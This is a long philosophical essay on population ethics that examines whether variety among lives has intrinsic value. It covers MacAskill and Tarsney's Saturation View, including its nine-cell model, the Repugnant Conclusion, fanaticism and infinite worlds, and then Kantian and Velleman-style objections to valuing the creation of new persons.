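MacAskill also has an argument that doesn't begin with whole worlds. Suppose you could live for an extraordinarily long time. You could have a wide range of wonderful experiences, or you could find the single best experience possible for you and repeat it again and again, without ever getting bored. He thinks most of us would choose the range. The argument then goes:

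1. A life of varied, wonderful experiences is better than a life in which the single best experience is repeated for ever.
2. One world is better than another if it would be better for you to live through every life in it.
3. So a world of varied, wonderful lives is better than a world in which the single best life is repeated.

The second premise comes from C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, who used an observer of this kind to make precise the idea that ethics is impartial. MacAskill would settle for the weaker claim that if variety matters within a life, it must matter at least somewhat across lives.

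The first premise might seem true only because we can't really imagine not being bored. Yudkowsky thinks that boredom is an important human value. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, he imagines a mind with nearly all our values except boredom, which replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time. According to a summary of Yudkowsky's 2009 writing on the subject, reposted by MinibearRex (2013) in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, we don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, but we do want to get bored with playing the same level of a video game, and changing the shade of the pixels shouldn't make it count as a new game.

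If Yudkowsky is right, people who became able to repeat one moment happily for ever would lose something they now value, so losing their boredom would not be purely an improvement. But this also makes the preference for variety look specific to humans. A mind that had never wanted novelty might lose nothing by repetition, and it is unclear why our taste should determine how good its life is.

In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) makes the much stronger claim that purely repeated pleasures, which introduce no new quality of pleasure, add nothing in themselves to how well a life goes. He thinks that loving another person or reading another great novel brings new pleasures, but that bodily pleasures soon become repetitive. Bramble is a hedonist, and this claim is part of his explanation of why Porky, a character invented by the philosopher Fred Feldman, does not have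 a very good life. Porky is a man who spends his days enjoying himself obscenely with pigs in a sty, and is never lonely, bored or in pain. When Chris Heathwood suggested giving Porky new farms, new animals and drugs, Bramble replied that most of this would only give him new ways of having the same pleasures.

The obvious objection is that repeated pleasures often seem good. Bramble mentions a woman who enjoys her coffee every morning, and someone who smells a gardenia for the hundredth time and is glad to be alive. He replies that many of these pleasures are subtly new, and the rest are useful because they relax us and keep us going until the next new one. But even if the hundredth smell is exactly like the others and has no further effects, it still seems to make that person's day better. Suppose each of a thousand identical cups of coffee gives one unit of pleasure. A simple hedonist counts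 1,000 units, while Bramble counts one. It seems more plausible that each cup adds something, though perhaps less than the cup before, and MacAskill's argument requires only this.

Timmerman and Pereira (2019), in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*, present Bramble with a dilemma. If repeated pains make a life worse but repeated pleasures don't make it better, he must accept a very implausible difference between pleasure and pain. If repeated pains don't count either, eternal pleasure can be no better for someone than eternal suffering. Suppose two people have each had one pleasure and one pain of the same kinds, and then one repeats the pleasure for ever while the other repeats the pain. If repetition makes no difference, their lives are equally good.

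Livermore defends treating pleasure and suffering differently, arguing that they are very different things and that we have no reason to assume they must follow the same rule. Whether or not this defense succeeds, the dilemma is much less severe for the weaker view that repeated pleasures count for less. But it arises again when we ask whether varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering, and even people who value variety have mixed feelings about that.

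### Whether lives are like moments

Variety may make a person's life better, but only if that person experiences it, and nobody experiences the variety of a world whose inhabitants never meet. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pressed a version of this objection against MacAskill, arguing that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse without making anybody else's better, which violates the Pareto principle.

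MacAskill replies that the same thing happens within a life. If you choose a varied life over repeating your best moment, the stages of you that get less than that could also complain. We would tell them that the life as a whole is richer. He suggests that we might think of all beings as parts of one collective person or, more poetically, that morally speaking we are all living one life.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A stage of a person lasts a moment and belongs to someone who remembers earlier stages and looks forward to later ones, whereas a person with a slightly worse life doesn't remember or look forward to the lives of strangers. We can test how much this matters by supposing that Lewis and Hare's observer forgets each life before starting the next, which is closer to how separate people live. An observer who remembered every life would have an obvious reason to want variety,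 but one who always forgot would experience each life as new, and it is much less clear that this observer should accept a worse life to have a different one.

MacAskill also replies that a strict Pareto principle would rule out any value besides welfare, including the value of art, knowledge and the natural world. Livermore similarly accepts that heteric welfarism violates the principle, since otherwise variety could only break ties. But we needed the Pareto principle to show that adding happy people isn't exactly neutral. Livermore solves this by keeping the principle for cases in which variety is the same. If Ann's life at level 8 would be as distinctive as her life at level 5, this restricted principle still implies that level 8 is better, and Broome's objection to neutrality still works.

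The separateness of people matters most when we can't help everyone. Livermore imagines that we have enough medicine to save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, homogeneous group. Variety gives us a reason to save the small group, but saving them for that reason seems to treat the others as less important because they are ordinary. Livermore accepts that equal respect may outweigh variety here. He thinks the case for variety is stronger if the scarce resource is a fertility treatment, because the choice then largely affects who will exist. The couples we turned away would still have a complaint, but no future child would. If Livermore is right, variety might be relevant to which minds we create without affecting what we owe to those who already exist.

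### Attempts to explain the intuition away

Perhaps variety is good only because it is useful, and we can't help counting its usefulness even in examples meant to exclude it. The Cosmos Institute gives a version of this explanation based on Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill. On this view, variety matters because people develop by meeting others who live differently, and learn which lives are worth living from what Mill called experiments in living. A planner who copied the highest-scoring life would bypass that learning.

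Formally, this explanation doesn't account for any of the three sets of thought experiments, because they either stipulate how well the lives go or leave nobody to benefit. The planner isn't essential either. Suppose billions of free people experiment for centuries and all independently settle on the same life. If this seems worse than an equally happy outcome in which they settled on different lives, then variety matters apart from discovery. But many people will find this outcome less troubling than Homogeneity, which suggests that some of our dislike of Homogeneity is dislike of whoever arranged it.

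A related explanation is that we are hedging. We aren't certain what is good, so we prefer a range of things, hoping that some of them are. This is a serious problem for the example of the blargh, the criftula and the dombit. If exactly one of the three kinds is worth having, choosing one of each guarantees one valuable object, while choosing three of a kind gives a one-in-three chance of three valuable objects and otherwise none. The expected number is one either way, but a cautious person would choose one of each even if they didn't care about variety. Hedging is a much smaller problem for Copied Colonies, because both plans create ordinary human lives, which we already have good reason to think are worth living. MacAskill considers both usefulness and hedging, and Homogeneity still seems worse to him.

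A varied world could also simply be nicer to look at. We compare worlds as onlookers, and a thousand identical lives are dull to watch even if each is wonderful to live. George Sher went further in 1999 and dismissed the intrinsic value of social diversity as personal opinion based on aesthetic taste. Baum and Owe reply that one could say the same of any intrinsic value, and that much of moral philosophy would be lost if the objection were sound.

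Their reply answers the objection that we are relying on intuition, but not the objection that this intuition is aesthetic. The clearest statement of it they could find, by the legal scholar Sienho Yee, calls diversity beautiful and glorious, which is how people describe paintings. The capsule is the weakest example, because we have the same preference about cups. In Copied Colonies, we are also judging a pattern that none of the colonists cares about. MacAskill's wonderful moment is a slightly stronger example, because we imagine having the experience instead of looking at it, but the world without it is full of even better experiences.

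We may also imagine copies as dull or lonely. Livermore notes that David Heyd, in objecting to the Repugnant Conclusion, wrote of a world "swarming" with people whose lives are barely worth living, as if poor lives must also be alike. We could also make the reverse mistake and picture lives that are alike as poor.

Homogeneity encourages this mistake. The best-off person in Variety may have had friends and a husband who were unlike her, but none of them exist in Homogeneity, where everyone is a copy of her. So either her copies are deceived about the people they love, or their life histories differ from hers. It is very hard to imagine such lives and believe they are as good as hers. Copied Colonies avoids this difficulty because each vessel contains a million different people, who can fall in love and quarrel as we do, and their near-copies are in other solar systems.

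A reader who commented on MacAskill's replies turned this into a theory of welfare. On this theory, relationships are part of what makes a life go well, and the best ones require people who differ from each other, so friendship with your own clone would be worth less. Copying a single person therefore couldn't produce the best future, even if variety had no value of its own. One would have to copy whole communities, and the commenter doesn't find it obvious that many copies of an improved Earth would be worse than a more varied world.

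This explanation does not apply to Worlds B and C, since each half of C can be a complete society with as many differences among its members as there are in B. It does not apply to Copied Colonies either, but the commenter's doubt does. *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* asks whether a cosmos in which everything happens twice is twice as good as one in which everything happens once. If all the lives in it are good, the total view implies that it is. A heteric welfarist can agree that the second run adds a great deal, because everyone in it has a good life, and still think that a different history with the same welfare would have added more. To hold that variety is good in itself, it is enough to prefer the different history when welfare is equal. It is harder to say how much welfare anyone should give up for variety, and it may be very little once the copies have friends, lovers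 and strangers of their own.

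## The Saturation View, an axiology that rewards variety

Someone who thinks variety is good in itself still has to say how much welfare it is worth and how it compares with having more minds. MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney have developed an answer, an axiology MacAskill calls the Saturation View, and he published a draft of it in April 2026. Roughly, each further experience of a familiar kind adds a little less value than the one before. MacAskill thinks this also helps with the Repugnant Conclusion, gambles on tiny probabilities and infinite populations, which all cause problems for the total view. He calls the draft a first stab and doesn't claim that anyone should simply believe the theory.

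### A proof that copies are better

MacAskill begins by proving that nearly all existing axiologies rank Homogeneity above Variety. The proof uses the Pareto principle and anonymity, the principle that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same number of individuals at each welfare level.

Suppose Variety contains three people with very different lives, at levels 90, 95 and 100, and Homogeneity contains three copies of the person at 100.

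1. Raise everyone in Variety to 100 without making their lives any more alike. By the Pareto principle, the resulting world, Variety*, is better than Variety.
2. Variety* and Homogeneity both contain three people at 100. By anonymity, they are equally good.
3. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

The total, average, critical-level and variable-value views all accept both principles.

Anyone who values variety should reject the second step, because Variety* is as good for everyone as Homogeneity and is more varied. Whether they must also reject the Pareto principle depends on whether the same people could exist in both worlds. If the person at 90 could have lived the life of the person at 100, the Pareto principle ranks Homogeneity above Variety even without anonymity. If nobody could have had such a different character and history, Homogeneity contains different people and the principle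 doesn't apply.

MacAskill allows one individual to have lives of different types, so he restricts both principles. Fixed-type Pareto applies only when the same individuals exist in both worlds and each has the same type of life in both. Fixed-type anonymity applies only when two worlds match in types as well as welfare levels. The first step of the proof satisfies the restricted Pareto principle, but the second step needs unrestricted anonymity.

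### Intensity and saturation

The Saturation View needs a map of everything that could be good for someone. By default the map contains experiences, though MacAskill also considers whole lives. Each experience has a type, which covers qualities such as whether it is visual, how complex it is, what it is about and whether it builds or fades. Its welfare level is not part of its type. A metric gives the distance between any two types, and a measure gives the size of each region of the map.

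We can then calculate the value of a world in three steps.

1. Each good experience adds intensity to its own point on the map and to nearby points. The amount is proportional to its welfare and falls to zero beyond a certain distance, called its reach.
2. A saturation function, φ, converts the total intensity at each point into illumination. More intensity always means more illumination, but the curve flattens as intensity rises and never passes 1.
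3. We add up the illumination over the whole map, giving each point *s* a weight *C*(*s*), which is the most value that a fully lit point can contribute.

In symbols, the value of a world without suffering is

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*),

where *I*(*s*) is the intensity at *s* and *μ* is the measure. By default, MacAskill calculates the illumination from bad experiences in the same way and subtracts it.

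He compares the map to a colour wheel with an array of small lights above it. Each new experience sends current to the lights over its own hue and the neighbouring ones. The first few experiences in one part of the wheel make it noticeably brighter, and later ones there make less and less difference.

How quickly the curve flattens is a separate choice. MacAskill favours what he calls soft saturation, in which value rises almost linearly until there are enormous numbers of very similar experiences. One such function is φ(*x*) = *x* / (1 + *x*^*k*)^(1/*k*). If *k* is 10, the curve at *x* = 0.5 is within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line.

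Soft saturation distinguishes the Saturation View from Unification, on which an exact copy adds nothing but a very slightly altered copy counts in full. MacAskill explains that on the Saturation View either copy adds almost as much as the original did. He tried basing the theory on Unification, but the best future would then have consisted of countless lives that differed only in trivial details.

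### A model with nine cells

MacAskill illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid in which each cell is a type of experience. An experience of one of the eight outer types spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally, so a corner type reaches four cells and an edge type reaches six. Experiences that are barely good or barely bad belong to the central type and reach only their own cell. The saturation function, φ(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 1), keeps each cell's contribution below 1, so every world scores less than 9.

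The scores in this table are not from MacAskill's draft but follow from his rules. In every row, total welfare is 18.

| How the welfare is divided | Score |
|---|---|
| 18 in one corner type | 3.27 |
| 18 in one edge type | 4.50 |
| 9 in each of two edge types that touch diagonally | 5.40 |
| 9 in each of two opposite edge types | 5.85 |
| 2.25 in each of the eight outer types | 5.83 |

Eighteen units of welfare in one edge type put 3 units in each of six cells. Since φ(3) is 0.75, the score is 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. With 9 units in each of two opposite edge types, the middle row of the grid gets 3 per cell and the other two rows get 1.5. Since φ(1.5) is 0.6, the score is 3 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.6 = 5.85. Reaching 5.85 with one edge type alone would take 39 units in each of its six cells, or 234 in total, which is thirteen times as much welfare.

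If 9 units stand for a billion excellent lives, world A scores 3.6, world B scores 4.5 and world C, with its two very different kinds of mind, scores 5.85. Number and variety both affect the score, but whether the two halves of C ever meet does not. This curve flattens very quickly, though. MacAskill suggests it might take trillions upon trillions of replicas to get even halfway to the ceiling. In that case, B and C would be almost equally good, and each would be nearly twice as good as A. At the scale of a few billion lives, variety would then matter little except in choosing between worlds that were otherwise equally good.

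In the last row of the table, the world with eight kinds scores lower than the world with two, because the eight overlap heavily in the middle of the grid while the two sit at opposite edges and cover it more evenly. So the theory rewards coverage of the map, not the number of kinds. Unlike Weitzman's index, it doesn't give the maximum score to a monoculture with one specimen of everything else, because one specimen adds very little coverage to its part of the map.

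### Blocking the Mere Addition Paradox

The Mere Addition Paradox first added barely happy people to an excellent world and then made everybody equally well off. MacAskill thinks both steps seem compelling because we forget to ask what happens to variety. He accepts them only in restricted forms:

- **Fixed-type dominance addition:** a world becomes no worse if everyone in it gains welfare, nobody's type changes, and we add others with positive welfare.
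- **Fixed-type non-anti-egalitarianism:** if the same individuals exist with the same types, the world with higher average welfare and more equality is better.

To see how this blocks the paradox, suppose the grid holds 10^49 beings of each outer type, all at level 10. The score is very close to 9. If we raise everyone slightly and add 10^100 central-type beings at level 0.001, the score rises a little. The next step would be to level everyone down to a barely positive welfare. In the model, the outer types cannot exist at such a low level, so we would have to turn every outer-type being into a central-type one, and the second principle doesn't cover changes of type. A world with only central-type beings occupies a single cell and scores less than 1, however many of them there are.

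MacAskill claims that the nine-cell model satisfies both restricted principles, but it satisfies only the first as he words them. Suppose one person has a life of the top edge type at level 18, and 99 people have lives of the bottom edge type at level 6. The score is about 8.19. If we move all hundred to level 7 without changing anyone's type, average welfare rises from 6.12 to 7 and everyone is equal, yet the score falls to about 7.56. It falls because the 99 people gain a total of 99 units in a part of the grid that already had a lot of welfare, while the one person loses 11 units in a part that had little.

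We can repair the principle by requiring that no type's total welfare falls. The Repugnant Conclusion is still blocked, because the barely happy beings can add little value. But the repaired principle is much weaker, because it no longer implies that we should favour equality between people of different kinds.

The Saturation View escapes some of Arrhenius's other impossibility theorems only by giving up the condition that, whatever the circumstances, some benefit is large enough to outweigh a slight loss to a badly off individual. When the map is nearly full, no benefit is large enough. MacAskill replies that the condition still holds wherever the relevant part of the map is far from full, which he expects to be true in the vast majority of situations.

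### Low-welfare confinement

The Saturation View avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if an assumption that MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement holds. Given some threshold for "barely positive" welfare, the highest value we could approach using only experiences below it must be less than the highest we could approach using only experiences above it.

Without it, the Repugnant Conclusion returns. If the outer types in the grid could exist at level 0.001, then 10^54 barely happy beings of each type would light the grid more brightly than the 10^49 of each type at level 10, because their total welfare would be ten times as great.

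Even with confinement, the theory avoids less of the Repugnant Conclusion than it seems to. It implies that some excellent world is better than every world of barely happy beings, but that excellent world may have to be unimaginably large. MacAskill thinks that filling the map would take trillions of trillions of different kinds of experience, each lighting only a minute part of it. Suppose ten billion people have excellent lives, each with a billion different experiences. Those 10^19 experiences, on a map that needs at least 10^24, reach at most a hundred-thousandth of its value. If barely happy experiences could light even one per cent of the map, a large enough number of them would be better than ten billion excellent lives, which is very close to the comparison that made the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant.

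MacAskill defends confinement in two ways. First, he says the map is itself a device for stating value judgements. It records only variety worth having, and the repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion is evidence that barely happy lives have little such variety. This is a legitimate way to build a theory, but the theory then can't also explain why the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Second, to assume the answer less directly, he asks us to imagine a future in which nothing is ever more than barely good. This would seem a terrible loss, partly because nothing in it would be truly wonderful.

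The second defence treats similarity between experiences as an independent fact. MacAskill argues that barely positive welfare is only a tiny part of the range of welfare, so it probably contains much less variety. But since welfare isn't part of an experience's type, a narrow range of welfare could still contain many types. His better argument is that a bike ride can be barely pleasant, but a flash of creative insight or a sense of the sublime perhaps cannot. If many kinds of experience are like insight and few are like the bike ride, confinement is true.

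One reader of MacAskill's forum summary thinks barely happy lives could just as easily be the more varied ones, and calls confinement an ad hoc patch. Faint tastes, passing thoughts and mild amusements come in many kinds, and most of them are hardly worth anything. But we don't know enough about possible experiences to say whether the reader is right.

Confinement is harder to defend for lives that mix great joy with great suffering. A reader pointed out, in comments published by Forethought, the research organisation where the draft appeared, that such a life can contain every kind of wonderful experience and still be barely worth living on balance. If we place whole lives on the map, MacAskill could deny that these lives have the right sort of variety, but that seems rather desperate. If we place experiences on it instead, the joys in those lives light the map as well as anyone else's do,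 so a world of such lives can be better than a world of excellent ones. MacAskill is inclined to accept this, because he doesn't find this version of the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant.

### A ceiling on value, and tiny probabilities

There is a limit to how good a world can be on the Saturation View, because illumination cannot exceed 1 at any point and the weights *C*(*s*) add up to a finite total. MacAskill needs both assumptions. If infinitely many separate regions had equal weight, we could increase value without limit by illuminating one after another.

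On the total view, if we maximise expected value, any certain good outcome is worse than a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one, an implication MacAskill calls fanaticism. The ceiling prevents this, because a chance *p* of the best possible world, with an empty world otherwise, is worth at most *p* times the ceiling. In the nine-cell model, a guaranteed score of 4.5 is therefore better than any such gamble with less than a one-in-two chance of success.

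A strong argument for fanaticism uses a series of trades. Each trade makes the welfare we would get ten times larger, but lowers the chance of getting it to 99.9% of what it was. Every trade looks worth taking, yet after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is less than one in a billion trillion. The next table applies the trades to the nine-cell model, starting with a guaranteed 18 units of welfare in one edge type and keeping all the welfare in that type.

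| Trades accepted | Chance of success | Welfare if it succeeds | Score if it succeeds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18 | 4.500 | 4.500 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 180 | 5.806 | 5.801 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 1,800 | 5.980 | 5.968 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 18,000 | 5.998 | 5.980 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 180,000 | 6.000 | 5.976 |

The first three trades are worth accepting and the fourth is not, because by then the extra welfare goes to a region that is almost full. Stopping there seems more principled than using an arbitrary cut-off for small probabilities, and it keeps the usual rules for maximising expected value.

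Diminishing returns alone do not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Another reader at Forethought notes that a logarithm also gives diminishing returns but has no upper limit. If φ were a logarithm, the thousandth copy would still add less than the first, but enough barely happy beings could raise the value of even the single central cell to any level, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return. To justify a ceiling, MacAskill relies on the further judgement that some rich and varied world is better than any number of replicas of one excellent life. That judgement gives people who share it a reason to limit the value of each region, but no reason to think that the regions add up to a finite total.

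### Infinite worlds

Infinite populations are a problem for the total view because infinity plus one is still infinity. If the universe already contains infinite happiness, ending a famine doesn't raise the total. If it also contains infinite suffering, the total is undefined.

One response, expansionism, compares infinite worlds by adding up welfare within larger and larger regions of space, so the result depends on where everyone is. MacAskill points out that moving infinitely many happy planets an inch closer together could make up for adding any finite number of dystopias. On the Saturation View, location is irrelevant, and every infinite world has a finite value because value has a ceiling. Adding a few happy beings of very different kinds to an infinite monoculture makes it better, because they fill parts of the map that were empty. On the total view, adding them would make no difference.

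The improvement has limits. MacAskill objects that the total view cannot rank infinitely many beings at level 2 above infinitely many at level 1. The simplest version of his own theory cannot do so either if all the beings are of the same type, because both populations saturate their region.

A more serious difficulty, which readers raised under both of MacAskill's posts, is that our universe may already be saturated. If it is infinite and varied enough, every possible kind of experience occurs in it infinitely often, and nothing anyone does can make the world better. MacAskill anticipates this and offers two replies. We could accept it and say that such a world is perfect. Or we could measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities, so that one more happy being would still make the world infinitesimally better. He leans towards the second.

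If we measure value with hyperreal numbers, saving a life still makes the world better, but only infinitesimally. Someone uncertain about cosmology can also appeal to the chance that the universe is finite and far from saturated. If that chance is not itself infinitesimal, it decides what we should do, because our choices otherwise have at most infinitesimal effects on value. Still, it is strange for the reason to end a famine to depend on the universe not being too large. On a separable view, we can at least say that ending the famine is a local improvement, even if we cannot compare the totals.

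### Better, but better for nobody

Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety harms somebody and benefits nobody. In his comment on MacAskill's post, he added that nobody living in Variety would care about the variety, and neither would the person who chose it if they had to live there too.

In the nine-cell model, two people at level 9 with lives of the same edge type score 4.5 together. If they had lives of opposite edge types, both at level 5, they would score 4.6. So if the same two people could live either way, the world would be better, on the Saturation View, with both of them far worse off.

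Tarsney has himself rejected another theory for allowing this. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) criticise the philosopher Kalle Grill's proposal to add up the average welfare of each generation. In their example, delaying one person's birth raises the sum from 37 to 45, even though all three people become worse off. They call this a decisive problem and argue that it comes from treating generations, instead of individuals, as the basic objects of concern. One could make the same objection to treating regions of a map as the basic objects of concern.

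MacAskill can reply that soft saturation makes such cases extremely rare. With only two people, value would almost equal total welfare, so lowering both from 9 to 5 would make the world much worse. But the problem returns when there are enough people for the curve to flatten, and it seems just as bad there. Anyone who thinks a change that makes everyone worse off cannot be an improvement should reject the Saturation View.

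*The Reified Referent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops Thornley's objection by comparing two worlds in which everyone is equally well off. In each, two beings live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage and the second a wonderful meal. In the other, both have the meal. All these experiences are equally good, so neither being would care which world they were in. The post concludes that the more varied world can be better only from the point of view of an onlooker who doesn't exist, and proposes that we reject any claim about value that we can't restate in terms of what somebody feels.

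That test rules out too much. In one of the post's examples, one person is at level 2 and another at level 10, in separate sealed rooms. The post doesn't explain why it would be better for both to be at 6, when neither would ever feel the inequality. By the post's own account, even adding welfare together requires a standpoint that nobody occupies, though its defense is that the person adding is at least counting things that exist. Differences between experiences also exist, even if nobody notices them. So the sealed rooms should trouble only those who think that equality between strangers has no value.

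A commenter called Vitalik worried about equality more directly. If a billion people have medium-good lives and some spare resources become available, the Saturation View might favour giving them all to a few people, because the lives of wealthy tycoons would be a new type. MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but replies that merely making someone richer or happier adds no variety, so the tycoons' lives would have to be different in kind. He also says that inequality is never good when variety is held fixed. That is true if everyone has the same type of life, but the example of the hundred people shows that it can fail when there are two types, even if nobody changes type.

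### Unusual people and new pleasures

If we place whole lives on the map, helping someone whose life is unlike anyone else's would add more value than helping someone ordinary, even if the ordinary person were worse off and would gain more. MacAskill considers this a major reason to place experiences on the map instead, since a good meal is then worth the same whoever eats it.

After that change, the theory favours unusual experiences wherever they occur. A reader at Forethought imagines that nobody has ever eaten an M&M or anything like one, while huge numbers of people have had lives of perfect bliss. One person's first M&M could then be worth more than any number of further lives of the same bliss. The example is remote under MacAskill's defaults, which would first require an astronomical number of nearly identical blissful lives. But the theory still implies it, and it seems at least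 as hard to accept as the conclusions the theory was supposed to avoid.

Placing experiences on the map also weakens the case against copying people. Another reader describes a "master of all trades" whose life includes friendship, romance, athletics, scholarship, art and every other major kind of good experience. Copies of that person might cover much of the map. A theory based only on experiences also doesn't rank Livermore's Right World, with its three identical lives, below his Left World. MacAskill mentions a two-stage version, which would first combine experiences into lives and then lives into a world. It might recover the objection to identical lives, but it would probably also bring back some of the bias towards eccentrics.

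### Ancient Egyptians and distant aliens

The Saturation View is not separable, so people whom a choice cannot affect may determine which option is better. In the nine-cell model, suppose we can add either a life of the top edge type at level 9 or a life of the bottom edge type at level 6. In an empty world, the first is better because it adds 3.6 units of value and the second adds 3. But if the ancient Egyptians had lives of the top edge type with a total welfare of 234, the second is better because it adds about 1.5 and the first adds only about 0.005.

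Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit raised this kind of objection against the average view, on which the welfare of the ancient Egyptians can determine whether it is good to have a child. Tarsney and colleagues extend it to people and animals who live at the same time but never interact. They doubt that an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child should have taken the Egyptians into account, or that we should wait to have children until there are fewer cicadas. They allow that some failures of separability may be unobjectionable. For example, inequality within a community might matter because its members have a morally significant relationship.

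MacAskill thinks it is natural to count close similarity as a relationship of that kind. If perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, that would seem relevant to whether we should create another or try something new. He also has a more speculative argument, based on Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity. If such continuity doesn't require a causal connection, an exact duplicate of me in a distant galaxy might count as a continuation of my life, and hardly anyone expects the value of the parts of a single life to be separable.

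The Saturation View is separable when populations have no similar experiences. MacAskill calls the cells that a population lights its footprint, and shows that the value of two populations together is the sum of their separate values if their footprints don't overlap. If each experience lights only a tiny part of the map, this will be true of most small populations. On Ng's variable-value view, by contrast, it is true of almost no two populations. MacAskill notes that, given some standard assumptions, only the total view and other critical-level views are fully separable, so anyone who rejects those has to accept some failure of separability.

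*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that, under certain circumstances, many non-additive axiologies have implications that converge with those of an additive counterpart. Something similar holds for small changes on the Saturation View. Against a large, fixed background, a small addition to a cell is worth roughly its welfare multiplied by the slope of the saturation curve at the cell's current intensity. In the nine-cell model, the slope is 1 when a cell is dark, 1/16 when its intensity is 3 and 1/1,600 when it is 39. For such additions, the theory resembles the total view with a different weight for each kind of experience.

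The exchange rates depend on facts we may never be able to discover. A commenter on MacAskill's forum summary objects that the experiences of distant aliens, which we don't know, could radically change the value of what we do. The commenter grants that this will rarely matter with small populations, but notes that the Repugnant Conclusion also concerns enormous ones. Someone who uses our intuitions about enormous populations to argue against the total view can't dismiss those intuitions when they count against the Saturation View.

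### Fitting the map to the answer

MacAskill acknowledges that, by default, the map, its distances and its weights are whatever mathematical structure produces a plausible axiology. The Cosmos Institute objects that he has calibrated the map to his own moral intuitions instead of basing it on independent facts about the world.

We have to test every axiology against intuitions, and nobody rejects the total view for being built around the idea that welfare matters. But the Saturation View has many more adjustable parts than the total view, which has none, or a critical-level view, which has one number. It has a space of types, a metric, a measure, a weight for every point, a reach that can vary with welfare, and a curve. It isn't surprising that some version fits our judgements about copies, barely happy lives and gambles all at once, so the fit is weaker evidence for the theory than it would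 be for a simpler one.

An independent account of how similar experiences are to one another would remove much of this freedom. We could then work out what the theory implies about a particular population before deciding whether we liked the answer. But low-welfare confinement would become a factual claim about which experiences are possible, and it might be false.

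## Agency, uniqueness and other grounds besides welfare

On the Saturation View, an experience adds value only through its welfare, so a mind whose experiences were all neutral would add nothing, however strange or intelligent it was. But a mind might also matter for reasons besides welfare, such as because it can reason and choose, or because there is nothing else like it.

### Whether more rational agents would be better

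Immanuel Kant held that rational agents are ends in themselves, with a value he called dignity. This suggests an argument for creating more of them:

1. Every rational agent has a value that does not depend on how useful or happy it is.
2. If things of some kind have value of this sort, the world is better for containing more of them.
3. So the world is better for containing more rational agents.

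If the argument works, world B would be better than world A even if the second billion people had lives at level 0.

Many Kantians reject the second premise, relying on Philip Pettit's distinction between promoting a value and honouring (or respecting) it. Someone who promotes peace tries to bring about as much of it as possible and might start one war to prevent two, while someone who honours peace behaves peacefully even if the result is less peace overall. T. M. Scanlon makes a similar point about friendship in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). If a man betrayed one friend to make several new ones, we wouldn't think he had shown how much he valued friendship. Scanlon thinks that appreciating the value of human life likewise mainly means seeing reasons not to destroy lives, to protect them and to want them to go well.

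These examples show that we shouldn't wrong one person to get more of what makes people valuable, but they leave open whether there is reason to have more of it when nobody is wronged. A friendless man who values friendship surely has some reason to make a friend, and adding a second billion people to world A betrays nobody.

### Velleman on creating persons

The philosopher David Velleman gives a more direct reason for rejecting the premise. In *Beyond Price*, he explains Kant's view that a person is a "self-existent end", which we should value given that it exists and not as something to bring into existence. The fitting response to such an end is respect, a kind of self-restraint that keeps us from violating a person's autonomy, and before a person exists there is nobody whose autonomy we could violate.

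Velleman separates the value *in* a person from what is good *for* that person. He adopts Stephen Darwall's view that something is good for you if it makes sense to want it for your sake, which implies that your good matters only if you do. Someone who comes to feel worthless may stop caring whether good things happen to them, because benefiting such a person no longer seems important. If your own value were only a value for somebody else, it would depend on whether that person mattered, and so on without end. Velleman concludes that the value in a person is not a benefit to anybody.

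Frances Kamm described being a person as an honour that someone in unbearable pain might decline. If it were an honour, we might confer it on people by creating them. Velleman replies that an honour goes to somebody, who can accept or refuse it, whereas people can only respect or violate their own dignity.

He reaches this view without Korsgaard's claim that whatever is good is good for someone. He thinks value requires someone who could appreciate it, but not someone who would benefit from it. So he can't reject the value of new minds merely because their creation would benefit nobody. His objection has to be that creating persons is the wrong way to respond to the value they have.

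Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, applies this to having children. He compares human life to art, which is worth creating well if it is worth creating at all. He considers a girl who decides to have a baby at fourteen. Everyone can predict that she will love the child and be thankful for him, yet she should have waited. Velleman explains that love depends on being acquainted with someone, and before the birth she could choose only whether to create a child, not whether to create *him*. The love she would later feel was therefore no reason to go ahead. This also helps explain why happy parents need not think a childless couple made a mistake. Broome and Morton, in *The Value of a Person*, discuss the same everyday thought, that a couple's wish for a child is a reason to have one although adding a person is not valuable in itself.

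Velleman also says that due consideration for human life requires us to ensure that humanity doesn't go extinct, though not to create any particular number of people. This claim fits less well with the rest of his view. If respect required only restraint, a generation that freely chose to have no children would violate nobody. To explain why that choice would be wrong, he seems to need some concern that there be people in the future, which is much closer to promoting a value.

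### What a consequentialist can reply

Consequentialists think the right response to any value is to promote it. Pettit argues that this is simpler than having two kinds of response, especially since people who honour some values are usually happy to promote others. Kantians who want there to be less pain in the world, for example, need to explain why rational agency calls for a different response.

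If we can save either one stranger or five without violating anyone's rights, most of us think we should save the five. This seems to support consequentialism, since a natural explanation is that it is better if more people survive. But Kantians have a good answer, which is that each of the five has a claim on our help. Merely possible people have no claims, so a principle for rescues does not apply to creation.

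Kant himself provides some support for promotion when he says that someone who neglects their talents may not be acting against humanity as an end, but is failing to promote it. Even on this reading, we are to promote the development of people who already exist, for example by teaching children to reason well. The passage therefore gives no reason to have more children.

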